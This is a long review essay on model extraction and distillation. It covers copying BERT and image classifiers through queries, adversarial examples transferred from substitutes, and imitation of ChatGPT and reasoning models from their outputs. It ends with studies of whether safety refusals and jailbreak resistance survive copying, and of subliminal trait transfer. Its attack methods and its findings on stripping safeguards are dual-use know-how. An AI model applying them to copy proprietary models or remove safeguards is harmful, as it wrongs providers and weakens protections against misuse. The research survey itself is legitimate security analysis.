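In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) copied classifiers built on BERT, a language model with public weights that developers adapted to particular tasks. Their copier had none of the target's training data and sent it either random strings of words or text from Wikipedia. For a target that answers questions about a paragraph, the copier built each question from random words in the paragraph, with a word such as "what" at the front and a question mark at the end.

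The questions were mostly gibberish, but the target's answers to them were enough to train a working copy. On real questions, the target scored 90.6 on F1, which measures word overlap between a given answer and the correct one. A copy trained on random paragraphs scored 79.1, and one trained on real Wikipedia paragraphs with the same kind of nonsense questions scored 86.1. Either attack would have cost about $115 at Google's prices for similar services. For the task of answering yes-or-no questions, training on random words never produced a useful model.

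| Target | Queries | Information returned | Copy's score | Target's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (Papernot and colleagues) | 6,400 | Label | 67.0% | 95.0% |
| 256 kinds of object (Orekondy and colleagues) | 60,000 | All probabilities | 75.4% | 78.8% |
| 200 bird species (Orekondy and colleagues) | 60,000 | All probabilities | 68.0% | 76.5% |
| Five stages of eye disease (Orekondy and colleagues) | 60,000 | All probabilities | 47.7% | 58.1% |
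| Positive or negative sentiment (Krishna and colleagues) | 67,349 | Label | 91.3% | 93.1% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (Krishna and colleagues) | 392,702 | Label | 77.1% | 85.8% |
| Questions about a paragraph, random-word queries (Krishna and colleagues) | 87,599 | Answer text | 79.1 F1 | 90.6 F1 |
| Yes-or-no questions (Krishna and colleagues) | 471,350 | All probabilities | 72.7% | 76.1% |

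These scores measure accuracy. The copies do worse on fidelity, which is how closely their answers match the target's. Krishna and colleagues trained five question-answering models on the same real data, changing only the random starting point. On real test questions, pairs of these models agreed at 90.4 F1 on average, while the best copy made with the standard number of queries agreed with its target at only 86.6. So a second model trained on the original data, without querying the target, would have matched the target more closely than the copy did.

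On nonsense questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, the order reversed, and the copy agreed with its target (59.2) more than the independently trained models agreed with each other (53.0). The copy had picked up only a little of the target's particular behaviour on strange inputs.

This comparison relies on a distinction between accuracy and fidelity made by Jagielski and colleagues, who also found that trained substitutes fall well short of functional equivalence. They instead tried solving directly for the weights of two-layer ReLU networks. According to Oliynyk and colleagues, those copies had very high fidelity, and every input that fooled the copy also fooled the target.

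### Copying images without any images

Random words can be used to copy a text classifier partly because each word already has meaning. Random pixels almost never form a recognizable picture, so copiers without suitable pictures have turned to generators, networks that produce images. In the MAZE attack, the generator learns to make images on which the target and the substitute disagree as much as possible. The substitute trains on the target's labels for these images until the two models agree, and the generator is then trained to produce images that cause new disagreements. The DFME attack works similarly.

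Copying a model with less data takes many more queries. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* puts the number at millions, compared with thousands for *Knockoff Nets*. A million queries would cost $1,000 to $2,000 at the rate Orekondy and colleagues quoted for image services ($1 to $2 per thousand), and would be much harder to hide. Oliynyk and colleagues report that MAZE performed better and needed far fewer queries when the copier had even a small part of the original training data. A later attack, DFMS-HL, needs only labels, not probabilities.

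### Budget and detail

Extra queries bring quickly diminishing returns. Krishna and colleagues' copy of the sentiment classifier reached 89.6% accuracy with about 6,700 Wikipedia queries and 91.4% with 67,000. A further tenfold increase brought no improvement. On the harder task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy rose from 68.0% with 39,000 queries to 77.8% with 393,000, then levelled off just below 80%.

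Whether a copier gains anything depends on how much correctly labeled data the same money would buy. On that second task, a model trained on about 39,000 real examples with correct labels scored 81.9%, better than any copy, including one trained on nearly 4 million of the target's answers. Copying did better on the task of answering questions about a paragraph, where 88,000 queries gave 86.1 F1 and a tenth of the real data, about 8,800 examples, gave 84.1.

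Hiding the probabilities protects some models much better than others. Krishna and colleagues' copies lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on each of three tasks when the copiers saw only labels. With labels alone, the copy of the 256-object classifier reached only 76% to 84% of the accuracy it had with full probabilities. The number of labels probably explains much of the difference. With two or three possible answers, probabilities add little to the label, but with 256 they rank every kind of object by its resemblance to the picture. Showing the top two probabilities restored the copy to 91% of its accuracy with full probabilities, and showing the top five restored it to 96%. Rounding all the probabilities to two decimal places reduced its accuracy by only 1%.

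Copiers have also found ways to compensate when a provider hides its confidence scores and returns only labels. Oliynyk and colleagues describe an attack in which the copier blanks out parts of an image, collects a label for each version and estimates the target's confidence from how often the label changes. In another, the copier overlays two photographs and requests a label for the composite. A substitute trained on these composites with labels alone did better than one trained on ordinary photographs with full confidence scores.

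Some interfaces return more than a probability. A bank might explain a refusal by describing the nearest application that its model would have accepted. For a linear model, the shortest path across the decision boundary is perpendicular to it, so the difference between the two applications reveals the boundary's orientation. Oliynyk and colleagues cite a proof that a linear model can be copied perfectly from one such explanation and a second one for the application described in the first.

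### How much came from the target

In the more successful experiments, the copier started with a good public model. Krishna and colleagues fine-tuned the same public BERT that the target came from and found that this made copying easier. Orekondy and colleagues started both their copies and their targets from networks already trained on ImageNet. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), which re-examined *Knockoff Nets*, lists a public pre-trained model among the attack's assumptions. The survey *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021) reports that in follow-up tests the copier could use a different architecture from the target's, provided both started from pre-trained networks.

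The public starting model therefore already had most of the ability to process images or text, and the target's answers trained the substitute to apply it to one task. Someone copying a general-purpose language model may want the abilities that the public starting model lacks, and these experiments provide little evidence about whether the target's answers can transfer those.

The narrowness of the tasks also makes the copies look more successful than they were. On Krishna and colleagues' yes-or-no questions, a program that always gave the more common answer would have been right 62.1% of the time. Their copy scored 66.8% with 9,427 queries, and the target scored 76.1%. The copy therefore had 88% of the target's accuracy but only a third of its advantage over the trivial program. With fifty times as many queries, the copy gained about three quarters of that advantage. Guessing would not raise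 scores in this way for writing software or proving a theorem, where a guess is almost always wrong. However, a language model may return pages of text, which contain far more information than a label, so each query can contribute much more to training a copy.

The test questions also usually come from the same dataset as the target's training data. This works for a classifier with a single task, but no one dataset represents everything people ask of a general model. Agreement with the target fell from 86.6 to 59.2 F1 on strange inputs, which suggests that tests on familiar inputs can miss large differences between a copy and its target.

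Recent work still builds on these attacks. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) reruns *Knockoff Nets* alongside a simpler attack that queries the target on a fixed set of inputs and trains on its probabilities. It gives the target 60% of each data set, the copier 20% and the test 20%. This split favors the copier, because its queries are much more like the target's training data than ImageNet photographs are like photographs of sparrows. The experimenters then create many variants of the copy by switching off a random 1% to 10% of its units, repeating this 5,000 times at each of ten settings. Such variants can have nearly the same accuracy and still disagree about particular inputs, so one copy's score can hide a good deal of variation.

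### Using a copy to fool the original

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong, although a person would still get it right. Such inputs are easy to find with access to the model's weights. Papernot and colleagues used a standard method, **x*** = **x** + *ε* · sgn(∇*c*), which changes every pixel of an image **x** by *ε* in the direction that increases *c*, the model's error on that image. The target's weights were secret, so they applied the method to the substitute and sent the altered images to the target.

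An inaccurate copy of a model can still help an attacker fool the original, as a toy example shows. Suppose the target accepts an input when *x*₁ − 0.8*x*₂ is positive, and the substitute accepts it when 1.5*x*₁ − 1.5*x*₂ is positive. Both accept (0.6, 0.5). To fool the substitute, the attacker lowers *x*₁ and raises *x*₂ by 0.2 each, which gives (0.4, 0.7). Both models now reject the input, because the substitute's score falls to −0.45 and the target's to −0.16. The attack works on both because it uses only the signs of the substitute's weights, which match the target's even though the weights themselves differ.

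With *ε* set to 0.3 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, the MetaMind classifier, which normally made about 5% errors, misclassified 84% of the altered digits from the better of the two substitutes and 79% of those from the trackpad version. The researchers also built simple logistic-regression substitutes for classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, using only 800 queries to each service. The Amazon-hosted classifier misclassified 96% of the images altered using these substitutes, and the Google-hosted one misclassified 89%. On traffic signs, alterations made with a substitute that was 60% accurate transferred about as well as those made with substitutes that were 71% accurate. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) showed that alterations also transfer between different types of model, such as from a logistic regression to a neural network.

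Transfer depends heavily on the size of the alteration. In one series of digit tests, 22% of altered images fooled the target at *ε* = 0.25, and 85% did at *ε* = 0.5. The substitute's design also matters, with rates ranging from 43% to 76% across nine designs. The largest drop came when Papernot and colleagues removed the layers specialised for images, though they describe the design's effect as limited.

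Papernot and colleagues studied two defences, adversarial training and defensive distillation. Only adversarial training stopped most transfer, and only when the training used large alterations. In adversarial training, the developer generates altered images throughout training and teaches the model to label them correctly. When the researchers trained a target with alterations of 0.3, the substitute's alterations fooled it 1.3% of the time at that size and 10% of the time at 0.4. When they trained with alterations of 0.15, those rates rose to 39% and 71%. Alterations computed from this second target's own weights fooled it less often, at 10% and 43%. The weaker training had flattened the target's slopes near training images, so they no longer pointed towards its errors, but the errors remained and the substitute's slopes led to them. Defensive distillation also flattens the slopes near training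 images. It blocked alterations computed from the target's own weights, but the substitute's alterations succeeded at every setting the researchers tried.

The attacker may be able to build the substitute without querying the target. Papernot and colleagues cite earlier work in which alterations made using a model with a different architecture, trained on separately collected data, often fooled the target. A published model for the same task can also serve as the substitute. Anyone can download it and use its gradients to prepare altered inputs, and the target's provider can't detect this by monitoring queries because it receives none until the first altered input arrives. Publishing one classifier can therefore expose others that do the same job, including those whose owners never released anything. *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!* (2021) extends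 the concern to text classifiers built on a public language model. Published language models may also help people find inputs that mislead closed ones.

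## Experiments in training language models on another model's outputs

A language model's reply can be thousands of tokens long, and someone copying the model can train on all of them. But most interfaces return only the tokens the model generated, without the probabilities it assigned to other possible tokens.

### What the text leaves out

Training adjusts a student model's weights to reduce a number called the loss, and the copier's choice of loss depends on what the interface returns. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) credits Hinton and colleagues (2015), among others, with originating training on a teacher model's predictions, and Kim and Rush (2016) with training on text sequences the teacher generates.

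Take a vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C. At some point in a text the teacher gives them the probabilities *p* = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and the student gives them *q* = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). If the copier can see all three of the teacher's probabilities, the student can learn to match the whole distribution. This is logit distillation, and its loss at this position is

*L*(full) = −Σₐ *p*(*a*) ln *q*(*a*) = −(0.7 ln 0.5 + 0.2 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.887.

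The loss reaches its minimum, about 0.802, when *q* equals *p*.

If the interface returns only text, the copier sees one token, *x*, and the loss is

*L*(text) = −ln *q*(*x*).

This comes to 0.693 if the teacher wrote A, 1.204 for B and 1.609 for C. The minimum is now zero, which the student reaches by giving the observed token a probability of 1. Training on a single A therefore pushes the student's probability for A towards 1, past the teacher's 0.7, and training on a single C pushes the student towards a token the teacher would write only one time in ten.

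These errors cancel out over many samples, because the average text loss, weighted by how often the teacher writes each token, equals the full loss. Estimating C's probability with a standard error of 0.01 would take about 900 samples from the same position, but the copier rarely sees a position twice because two replies to the same question soon diverge. Distillation from text still works because the student learns from many similar positions at once.

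Most people who distil reasoning models train on text generated by the original model. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026) attributes this partly to the method's simplicity. Someone copying a commercial model usually has only its text to train on.

### Imitating ChatGPT in 2023

In March 2023, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) reported that they had made Alpaca by fine-tuning LLaMA 7B, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, on 52,000 examples of following instructions generated by OpenAI's text-davinci-003. They put the cost of reproducing the model at under $600. In a preliminary evaluation, Alpaca behaved much like text-davinci-003 on single requests. Stanford CRFM (2023), the research centre that released it, allowed only academic use, partly because OpenAI's terms prohibited using its outputs to develop competing models.

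Other imitations followed within weeks, including Vicuna, whose developers claimed it had 90% of the quality of ChatGPT and Google's Bard. Many people in the industry concluded that closed models would soon lose their advantage.

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested that conclusion in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. They gathered their main collection from output that ChatGPT's users had already posted online, without querying the model themselves. It included about 50,000 conversations from the website ShareGPT, 27,000 answers from a public data set and 10,000 exchanges from chat servers. A provider can't detect this kind of copying by monitoring its own traffic. For a second, smaller collection, they prompted ChatGPT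 to write 6,000 factual questions with short answers.

About 70 crowd workers then compared the student models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model wrote each answer. They judged roughly 70% of the best student model's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. The researchers had left out programming prompts because crowd workers could not reliably judge the answers.

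Standard tests gave a very different result. The researchers used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and Natural Questions, which tests factual knowledge. Training on ChatGPT's conversations did not improve the students on any of them, and more conversations did not help. On Natural Questions, the scores even fell:

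| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| No imitation data | 17 | 20 |
| Broad collection of ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 ChatGPT questions and answers in the style of the test | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. Training on the small, targeted collection closed 7 of the 11 points between the larger LLaMA and ChatGPT, while training on the broad one widened the gap. Copying one narrow skill was therefore much easier than copying a general assistant.

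The crowd workers seem to have responded to style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA did the same 13% of the time, and a student trained on 150 million tokens did so 81% of the time. A second ChatGPT answer to the same prompt was also a list 83% of the time. The students also picked up ChatGPT's confident tone, but their answers contained more factual errors.

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a better base model would help far more than additional imitation data. They noted that their imitation data was about a thousand times smaller than the data used in pretraining, a model's initial training on general text. Part of the drop on Natural Questions may come from a mismatch in style, since the student models had learned to chat and the test favors short answers. The researchers trained the students only on finished answers, and they note that having ChatGPT grade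 the students' own attempts could change the result.

### Training on reasoning traces

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model that writes a long reasoning trace before it answers, and six smaller models trained on R1's outputs. According to the company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek made the smaller models by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama open-weight models on 800,000 examples generated with R1. It did not use reinforcement learning on them afterwards.

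The company tested them on the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), 500 competition problems from the MATH collection, the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond, and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. In the table, 32B means 32 billion parameters.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
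| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Llama 70B student | 70.0% | 94.5% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
| Qwen 32B student | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Qwen 14B student | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Llama 8B student | 50.4% | 89.1% | 49.0% | 39.6% |
| Qwen 7B student | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
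| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% | 32.9% |

These gains are much larger than those the imitators of 2023 achieved on standard tests. Even the smallest student beat GPT-4o, then a leading commercial model without reasoning traces, on both mathematics tests, though it did only about half as well on programming.

The row for reinforcement learning only best shows what a copier gains. DeepSeek trained a 32B Qwen base model for more than 10,000 steps on problems in mathematics, code and science, without any of R1's traces. It scored 25.6 points below the distilled student on AIME and 17 points below it on LiveCodeBench. A developer with no stronger model to learn from would have to rely on something like this slower method.

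DeepSeek designed both training runs in this comparison, and a better recipe for reinforcement learning might have narrowed the gap. The calculation also leaves out the cost of R1, which DeepSeek built by applying reinforcement learning to a model with 671 billion parameters. A copier avoids that cost, but DeepSeek had R1's full reasoning, which someone copying a closed model may not get.

### How few examples are enough

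In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried the same thing with 1,000 examples. They collected 59,029 difficult questions, had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write a reasoning trace and an answer for each, and selected 1,000. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 processors. The model's AIME score rose from 8 of 30 problems (26.7%) to 15 (50.0%).

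They then added budget forcing, which controls how long the model reasons. The operator can cut a trace short by making the model answer, or extend it by adding "Wait" when the model would otherwise stop. With budget forcing, the student solved 17 of the 30 problems, compared with 18 for its teacher. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, found that most of the apparent benefit of longer reasoning in such models comes from their lower scores when the operator cuts them off early. This criticism doesn't affect the rise from 8 problems to 15, which came from fine-tuning alone.

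A table by Muennighoff and colleagues also lists the scores of several other 32B models trained on reasoning traces, with each teacher's AIME score in brackets.

| Student | Teacher | Examples | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sky-T1 | QwQ-32B-Preview (50.0%) | 17,000 | 43.3% |
| s1 without budget forcing | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (60.0%) | 1,000 | 50.0% |
| s1 trained on the full collection | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (60.0%) | 59,000 | 53.3% |
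| Bespoke-32B | R1 (79.8%) | 17,000 | 63.3% |
| DeepSeek's Qwen 32B student | R1 (79.8%) | 800,000 | 72.6% |

The students' scores correlate more closely with their teachers' scores than with the number of examples. Training on 59,000 of Gemini's traces instead of 1,000 gained one problem out of 30, which could easily be chance. Sky-T1 and Bespoke-32B learned from the same number of examples, and the one with the stronger teacher scored 20 points higher. The teams used different questions and training methods, so the table is only suggestive.

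### Summaries in place of full traces

Providers that hide their models' reasoning often show a summary instead. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (March 2026), Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov tested how well a model can learn from such summaries. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the answers and reasoning summaries of GPT-5.4 mini, a commercial OpenAI model. The fine-tuned Llama model scored 16.4% on MATH-500, compared with 52.4% when they replaced the summaries with long synthetic traces. Another model wrote these traces to fit GPT-5.4 mini's answers, because GPT-5.4 mini's own traces were hidden.

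This result suggests that students need to see the reasoning steps, but it probably overstates how much they gain from them. Training on short outputs can make a model worse. In the same work, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 71.2% to 61.0% on MATH-500 after fine-tuning on R1's answers without the reasoning. The 36-point gap between the two Llama students may therefore reflect both a benefit from long traces and harm from the summaries. Some of what the better student learned may also have come from the model that wrote the synthetic traces rather than from GPT-5.4 mini.

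*Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (April 2026) describes students trained on a teacher's actual records of completing tasks on websites, including the reasoning it wrote before each action. The experimenters trained four versions with different amounts of this reasoning and measured how often each completed tasks in WebArena, a set of test websites.

| Reasoning in the training data | Tasks completed |
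|---|---|
| Complete, about 1,000 characters per block | 41.5% |
| None | 33.6% |
| Cut to 500 characters per block | 31.0% |
| Cut to 250 characters per block | 26.8% |

Students trained on truncated reasoning did worse than students trained on none. The experimenters suggest that truncated traces taught the students to stop in the middle of a thought. Summaries are complete, so these figures are better evidence about truncation than about summarising. Another result is more relevant to summaries. When the experimenters gave the teacher a larger reasoning budget, its visible traces did not get longer, and the student's success rate fell to 24.4%. They think that more of the teacher's reasoning was hidden and that the visible traces only summarised it, but they did not test this explanation.

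*Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing* (2026) reports that longer traces noticeably lowered students' scores when limited memory restricted how much text they could handle. Full traces help a student that has room for them, but a copier whose machines have little memory may do better with short ones.

### Code and tool use

Programming skill transferred less completely than mathematics in DeepSeek's experiments, especially to small students. The 1.5B student reached 86% of R1's score on MATH-500 but only 26% on LiveCodeBench. The 32B student reached 97% and 87%. MATH-500 was easier for every model, which explains part of the difference, but the 32B student still reached 91% of R1's score on AIME, a hard mathematics test.

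Synthetic traces have also worked less well for programming. *TraceForge* (2026) reports that the method Zhang's team used gave weaker results on code, which the researchers associated with mismatches in style and format. This link is plausible because a program with one misplaced symbol may not run, while a mathematical argument can still be correct if it is clumsily worded.

The WebArena experiment offers some evidence that a student model can learn tool use, where a model acts through a browser or other software, without seeing its teacher's reasoning. The student completed 33.6% of tasks after training only on the teacher's actions, and adding the written reasoning raised that by another 8 percentage points. A copier can therefore learn much of the skill from actions alone, which providers can't easily hide because the customer's software has to carry them out.

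### Can a student pass its teacher?

One of the copied image classifiers was more accurate than its target. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) ran the most systematic experiments on language models in *Distillation Scaling Laws*. They trained students and teachers of between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. The students were trained on the teacher's full probabilities from the start of pretraining, which gave them a large advantage over a copier who collects only text.

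They measured each model by its cross-entropy, which is the average of −ln *q*(*x*) over human-written text, so lower is better. Their formula predicts the student's cross-entropy, *L*(S), from the teacher's, *L*(T):

*L*(S) = *L*(T) + *L*(T)^(−*c*₀) · [1 + (*L*(T) / (*d*₁*L*₀))^(1/*f*₁)]^(−*c*₁*f*₁) · (*A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*)^*γ*

Here *N* is the number of parameters in the student, *D* is the number of tokens it trains on, and *L*₀ is the cross-entropy the same student would reach if trained without a teacher. The other letters are positive constants the researchers fitted to their results.

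The last factor shrinks when the student is larger or is trained on more tokens, which brings the student closer to its teacher. The two factors before it grow as the teacher improves. A better teacher therefore lowers the first term but is harder to imitate, and beyond some point the difficulty outweighs the benefit. Researchers call this the capacity gap. A copier with a small student may do better by querying a weaker model than by querying the best one on the market.

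*Beyond Imitation* describes a related problem with reasoning traces. A strong teacher model's solution may be correct but useless to a particular student model that can't follow its steps. The paper measures this by giving the student the beginning of a correct solution and counting how often it can finish the rest.

Because every constant is positive, the formula always predicts that the student will perform worse than its teacher. In the experiments, however, some students outperformed their teachers. Busbridge and colleagues link these cases to weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a capable student learns from a less capable teacher and outperforms it. A company already close to its rival might benefit in this way, but a copier who queries a much stronger model is training a student less capable than its teacher.

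The students that learned from text mostly scored below their teachers. All six of DeepSeek's students scored below R1 on every test in the table, and s1 came within one AIME problem of Gemini. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) reports the same pattern for students with fewer than a billion parameters that learned to summarise articles. A teacher that reasons before it writes scored 88.6 on a checklist for good summaries, and its student scored 75.1. A teacher of the same size that does not reason scored 68.8, and its student scored 56.9, no better than before training.

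However, a copier can keep training a student after distillation. *DeepSeek-R1* notes that adding reinforcement learning could have improved the distilled students substantially. Once a student can check its own answers, its teacher's ability no longer limits it. A copier could also combine several teachers with different strengths to produce a student that is better overall than any of them.

### New ability or old?

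Researchers disagree about whether fine-tuning on a few thousand examples gives a model new abilities or brings out ones it already had. The answer affects how much of a student's performance we should attribute to the teacher. If the base model could nearly do the task already, a developer could probably have brought out the ability without querying the teacher.

Muennighoff and colleagues favour the second explanation. They suggest that Qwen was exposed to large amounts of reasoning during pretraining and that their 1,000 examples "just activate" what it had learned. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) draws the same conclusion from the same result. In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues had similarly described fine-tuning as a lightweight way to get a model to use knowledge it already has. They also warned that training a model on facts it hasn't learned may teach it to guess.

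Several findings support this view. A thousand examples seem too few to teach competition mathematics from scratch. The researchers graded only 53.6% of the answers in s1's training examples as correct, so the student can't have learned mainly by memorising right answers. Reinforcement learning can also produce reasoning without a teacher to imitate. DeepSeek trained its base model using only rewards for correct and properly formatted answers, and the model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

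A recent base model may have been trained on other models' reasoning traces from the web, so its reasoning ability may have come from those models. To address this, DeepSeek repeated the experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released in August 2024, before OpenAI's first reasoning model. After reinforcement learning, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's fine-tuned version.

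Other findings suggest that the teacher contributes something. The s1 team trained mostly on questions Qwen had failed, and taking the most common of 64 answers from the original Qwen did not match the fine-tuned model. DeepSeek's 32B student also beat the version trained by reinforcement learning alone by a wide margin. If R1's traces only brought out abilities the base model already had, reinforcement learning should have found more of them. But reinforcement learning might be a less efficient way to find them, and a vote among 64 answers can't reveal an ability that produces the right answer only occasionally.

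Part of the disagreement is about what counts as having an ability. Suppose a problem requires ten correct choices in a row, and the base model gets each one right with a probability of 0.5. It solves the problem about once in 1,000 attempts (0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001). If fine-tuning raises each probability to 0.95, the fine-tuned model succeeds about 60% of the time. In one sense the base model could already solve the problem, but the ability is new for someone who can't recognise the right solution among a thousand attempts.

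An experiment could separate the two explanations in the following way:

1. Choose a base model whose pretraining data is public, so that nobody has to guess what it has read.
2. Have it attempt a set of hard problems thousands of times each, check the answers automatically, and set aside the problems it never solves. If it fails 3,000 times in a row, its chance of success is probably below 0.1%.
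3. Fine-tune one copy on a strong teacher's traces and another on the base model's own successful traces, with the same number of examples, the same lengths and the same format.
4. Test both copies on new problems of the kind the base model never solved.

To test whether a strong teacher adds new ability, one copy of a model can be fine-tuned on the teacher's traces and another on the model's own. If both copies improve equally, the fine-tuning brought out existing ability, but if only the copy with the strong teacher solves the new problems, the teacher added ability the model lacked. The s1 experiment did not include a copy trained on the model's own traces, and DeepSeek's comparison changed both the training method and the data source.

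*Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) offers a finer-grained method. It calculates how probable each sentence in a distilled student's output was for the teacher, for the student before training and for the student after training. A sentence that was likely for the teacher but unlikely for the original student probably came from the teacher. The paper cautions that the original student might already have been able to produce such a sentence, so this method also measures a change in probability and can't prove that an ability is new.

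### What a copier needs to start with

A strong base model matters most. Stanford CRFM said Alpaca needed two things, a good pretrained model and good examples. DeepSeek trained six base models on the same teacher's outputs, and the resulting students' AIME scores ranged from 28.9% to 72.6%. Size was not the only factor, since the Qwen 32B student scored slightly higher than the Llama student with more than twice as many parameters. Most copiers could not afford to train a base model this good, but they can download one from Alibaba or Meta.

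Fine-tuning needs little computing power. The final s1 run took 7 processor-hours, and training on all 59,000 examples took 394. At an assumed rental price of $3 per processor-hour, those runs would cost about $21 and $1,200, excluding queries, failed attempts and the salaries of skilled staff. Reinforcement learning costs much more, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports that early attempts with 7B and 16B models produced no meaningful improvement on AIME.

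Skill in selecting data may be the hardest part to buy. The s1 team first removed failed requests and badly formatted questions, reducing the set from 59,029 to 51,581. They then removed every question that either of two Qwen models could already answer, which left 24,496. From these, they selected 1,000 across 50 subjects, favouring questions with long reasoning traces. A model trained on these examples scored 50.0% on AIME, compared with 36.7% for one trained on 1,000 chosen at random from the well-formatted questions. The team used another company's closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to grade answers and sort questions by subject.

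Plausible rules for choosing training data can also fail. *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing* examined an earlier method that measures the student model's uncertainty once and uses it to pick examples. Students trained this way improved at first and then got much worse. A student's uncertainty changes as it learns, so a copier who relies on it has to keep measuring it.

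Selecting training examples is easiest where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and much of programming. DeepSeek found it much harder to define a reliable score for long-form writing and open-ended questions. Anyone copying those abilities has to pay experts to judge the examples, since ordinary raters are likely to miss the kind of factual errors that early imitations of ChatGPT made.

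## Tests of whether safeguards survive copying

A model that learns to write code from another model's answers doesn't necessarily learn when to refuse. In February 2026, while accusing three Chinese companies of copying Claude, Anthropic warned that models built through illicit distillation are "unlikely to retain" the safeguards that stop people from using AI for weapons or cyberattacks. It cited no test of this. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported that much of the apparent progress of Chinese models rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and that the Chinese models' security properties can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may miss.

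The argument has three premises:

1. Refusals make up little of the data a copier collects, or the copier filters them out.
2. The copier adds no equally strong safeguards.
3. The copied skills include dangerous ones.

Some safeguards can't pass to a student model. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), distinguishes model-level from system-level safeguards. Training builds model-level safeguards into the weights. System-level safeguards, such as a separate classifier that screens requests, run on the provider's servers.

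### Refusals before and after distillation

Refusals are probably rare in the data copiers collect. Anthropic says the three companies mainly wanted coding, tool use and reasoning, and Claude has little reason to refuse such requests. Copiers can discard any refusals they receive, since these don't help train a model to code. But Anthropic also says that DeepSeek had Claude write inoffensive alternatives to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects. If so, a copier can also use the model it copies to train its own model to avoid subjects the copier chooses.

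A lack of refusals in the data would explain why a student fails to acquire its teacher's safeguards. Distillation can also weaken safeguards the student already has, and many copiers start from a model that has them. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports this effect in several model families. After training on a teacher's answers to harmless tasks, models that had already learned to refuse harmful requests became better at following instructions but also complied with more of the harmful requests in standard tests. The prompt template, the fixed text placed around each request, made this effect worse.

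The experimenters used only LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. They expect training all the weights to produce the same effect, though perhaps of a different size. They also used other models to judge which answers were harmful.

Including refusals in the training data doesn't necessarily pass on a teacher's safeguards. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes an attempt to make students resist jailbreaks in many languages by training them on answers from o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. Jailbreaks are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. They succeeded against o1-mini only 3.1% of the time, but training on its answers made the students less safe. The researchers suggest that the students magnified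 the teacher's small weaknesses. They also note that a teacher's refusal can depend on internal reasoning that is missing from the answers used to train the student.

In earlier work, fine-tuning on entirely harmless data chosen by people also weakened a model's safeguards. Some of the loss of safeguards after copying may therefore come from further training of any kind. To isolate the effect of copying, an experimenter could train one student model on a teacher's answers and another on the same number of human-written answers to the same questions, then compare how often each refuses harmful requests.

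Distillation can also preserve safeguards when a developer designs it to. *SafeSteer* (2026) adjusted a teacher so that it refused nearly everything, including almost all of 805 harmless requests. The paper reports that students built on four different models picked up the teacher's safety features without refusing harmless requests. This kind of adjustment normally requires access to the teacher's internal calculations, which someone copying a commercial model doesn't have. Whether safeguards survive depends on the training method and on whether the copier wants to keep them.

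### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A teacher might pass on its caution through answers that contain no refusals. Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered an effect of this kind, which they called subliminal learning. In the experiment, as described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tuned a student on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes chose cats, although its training data never mentioned them.

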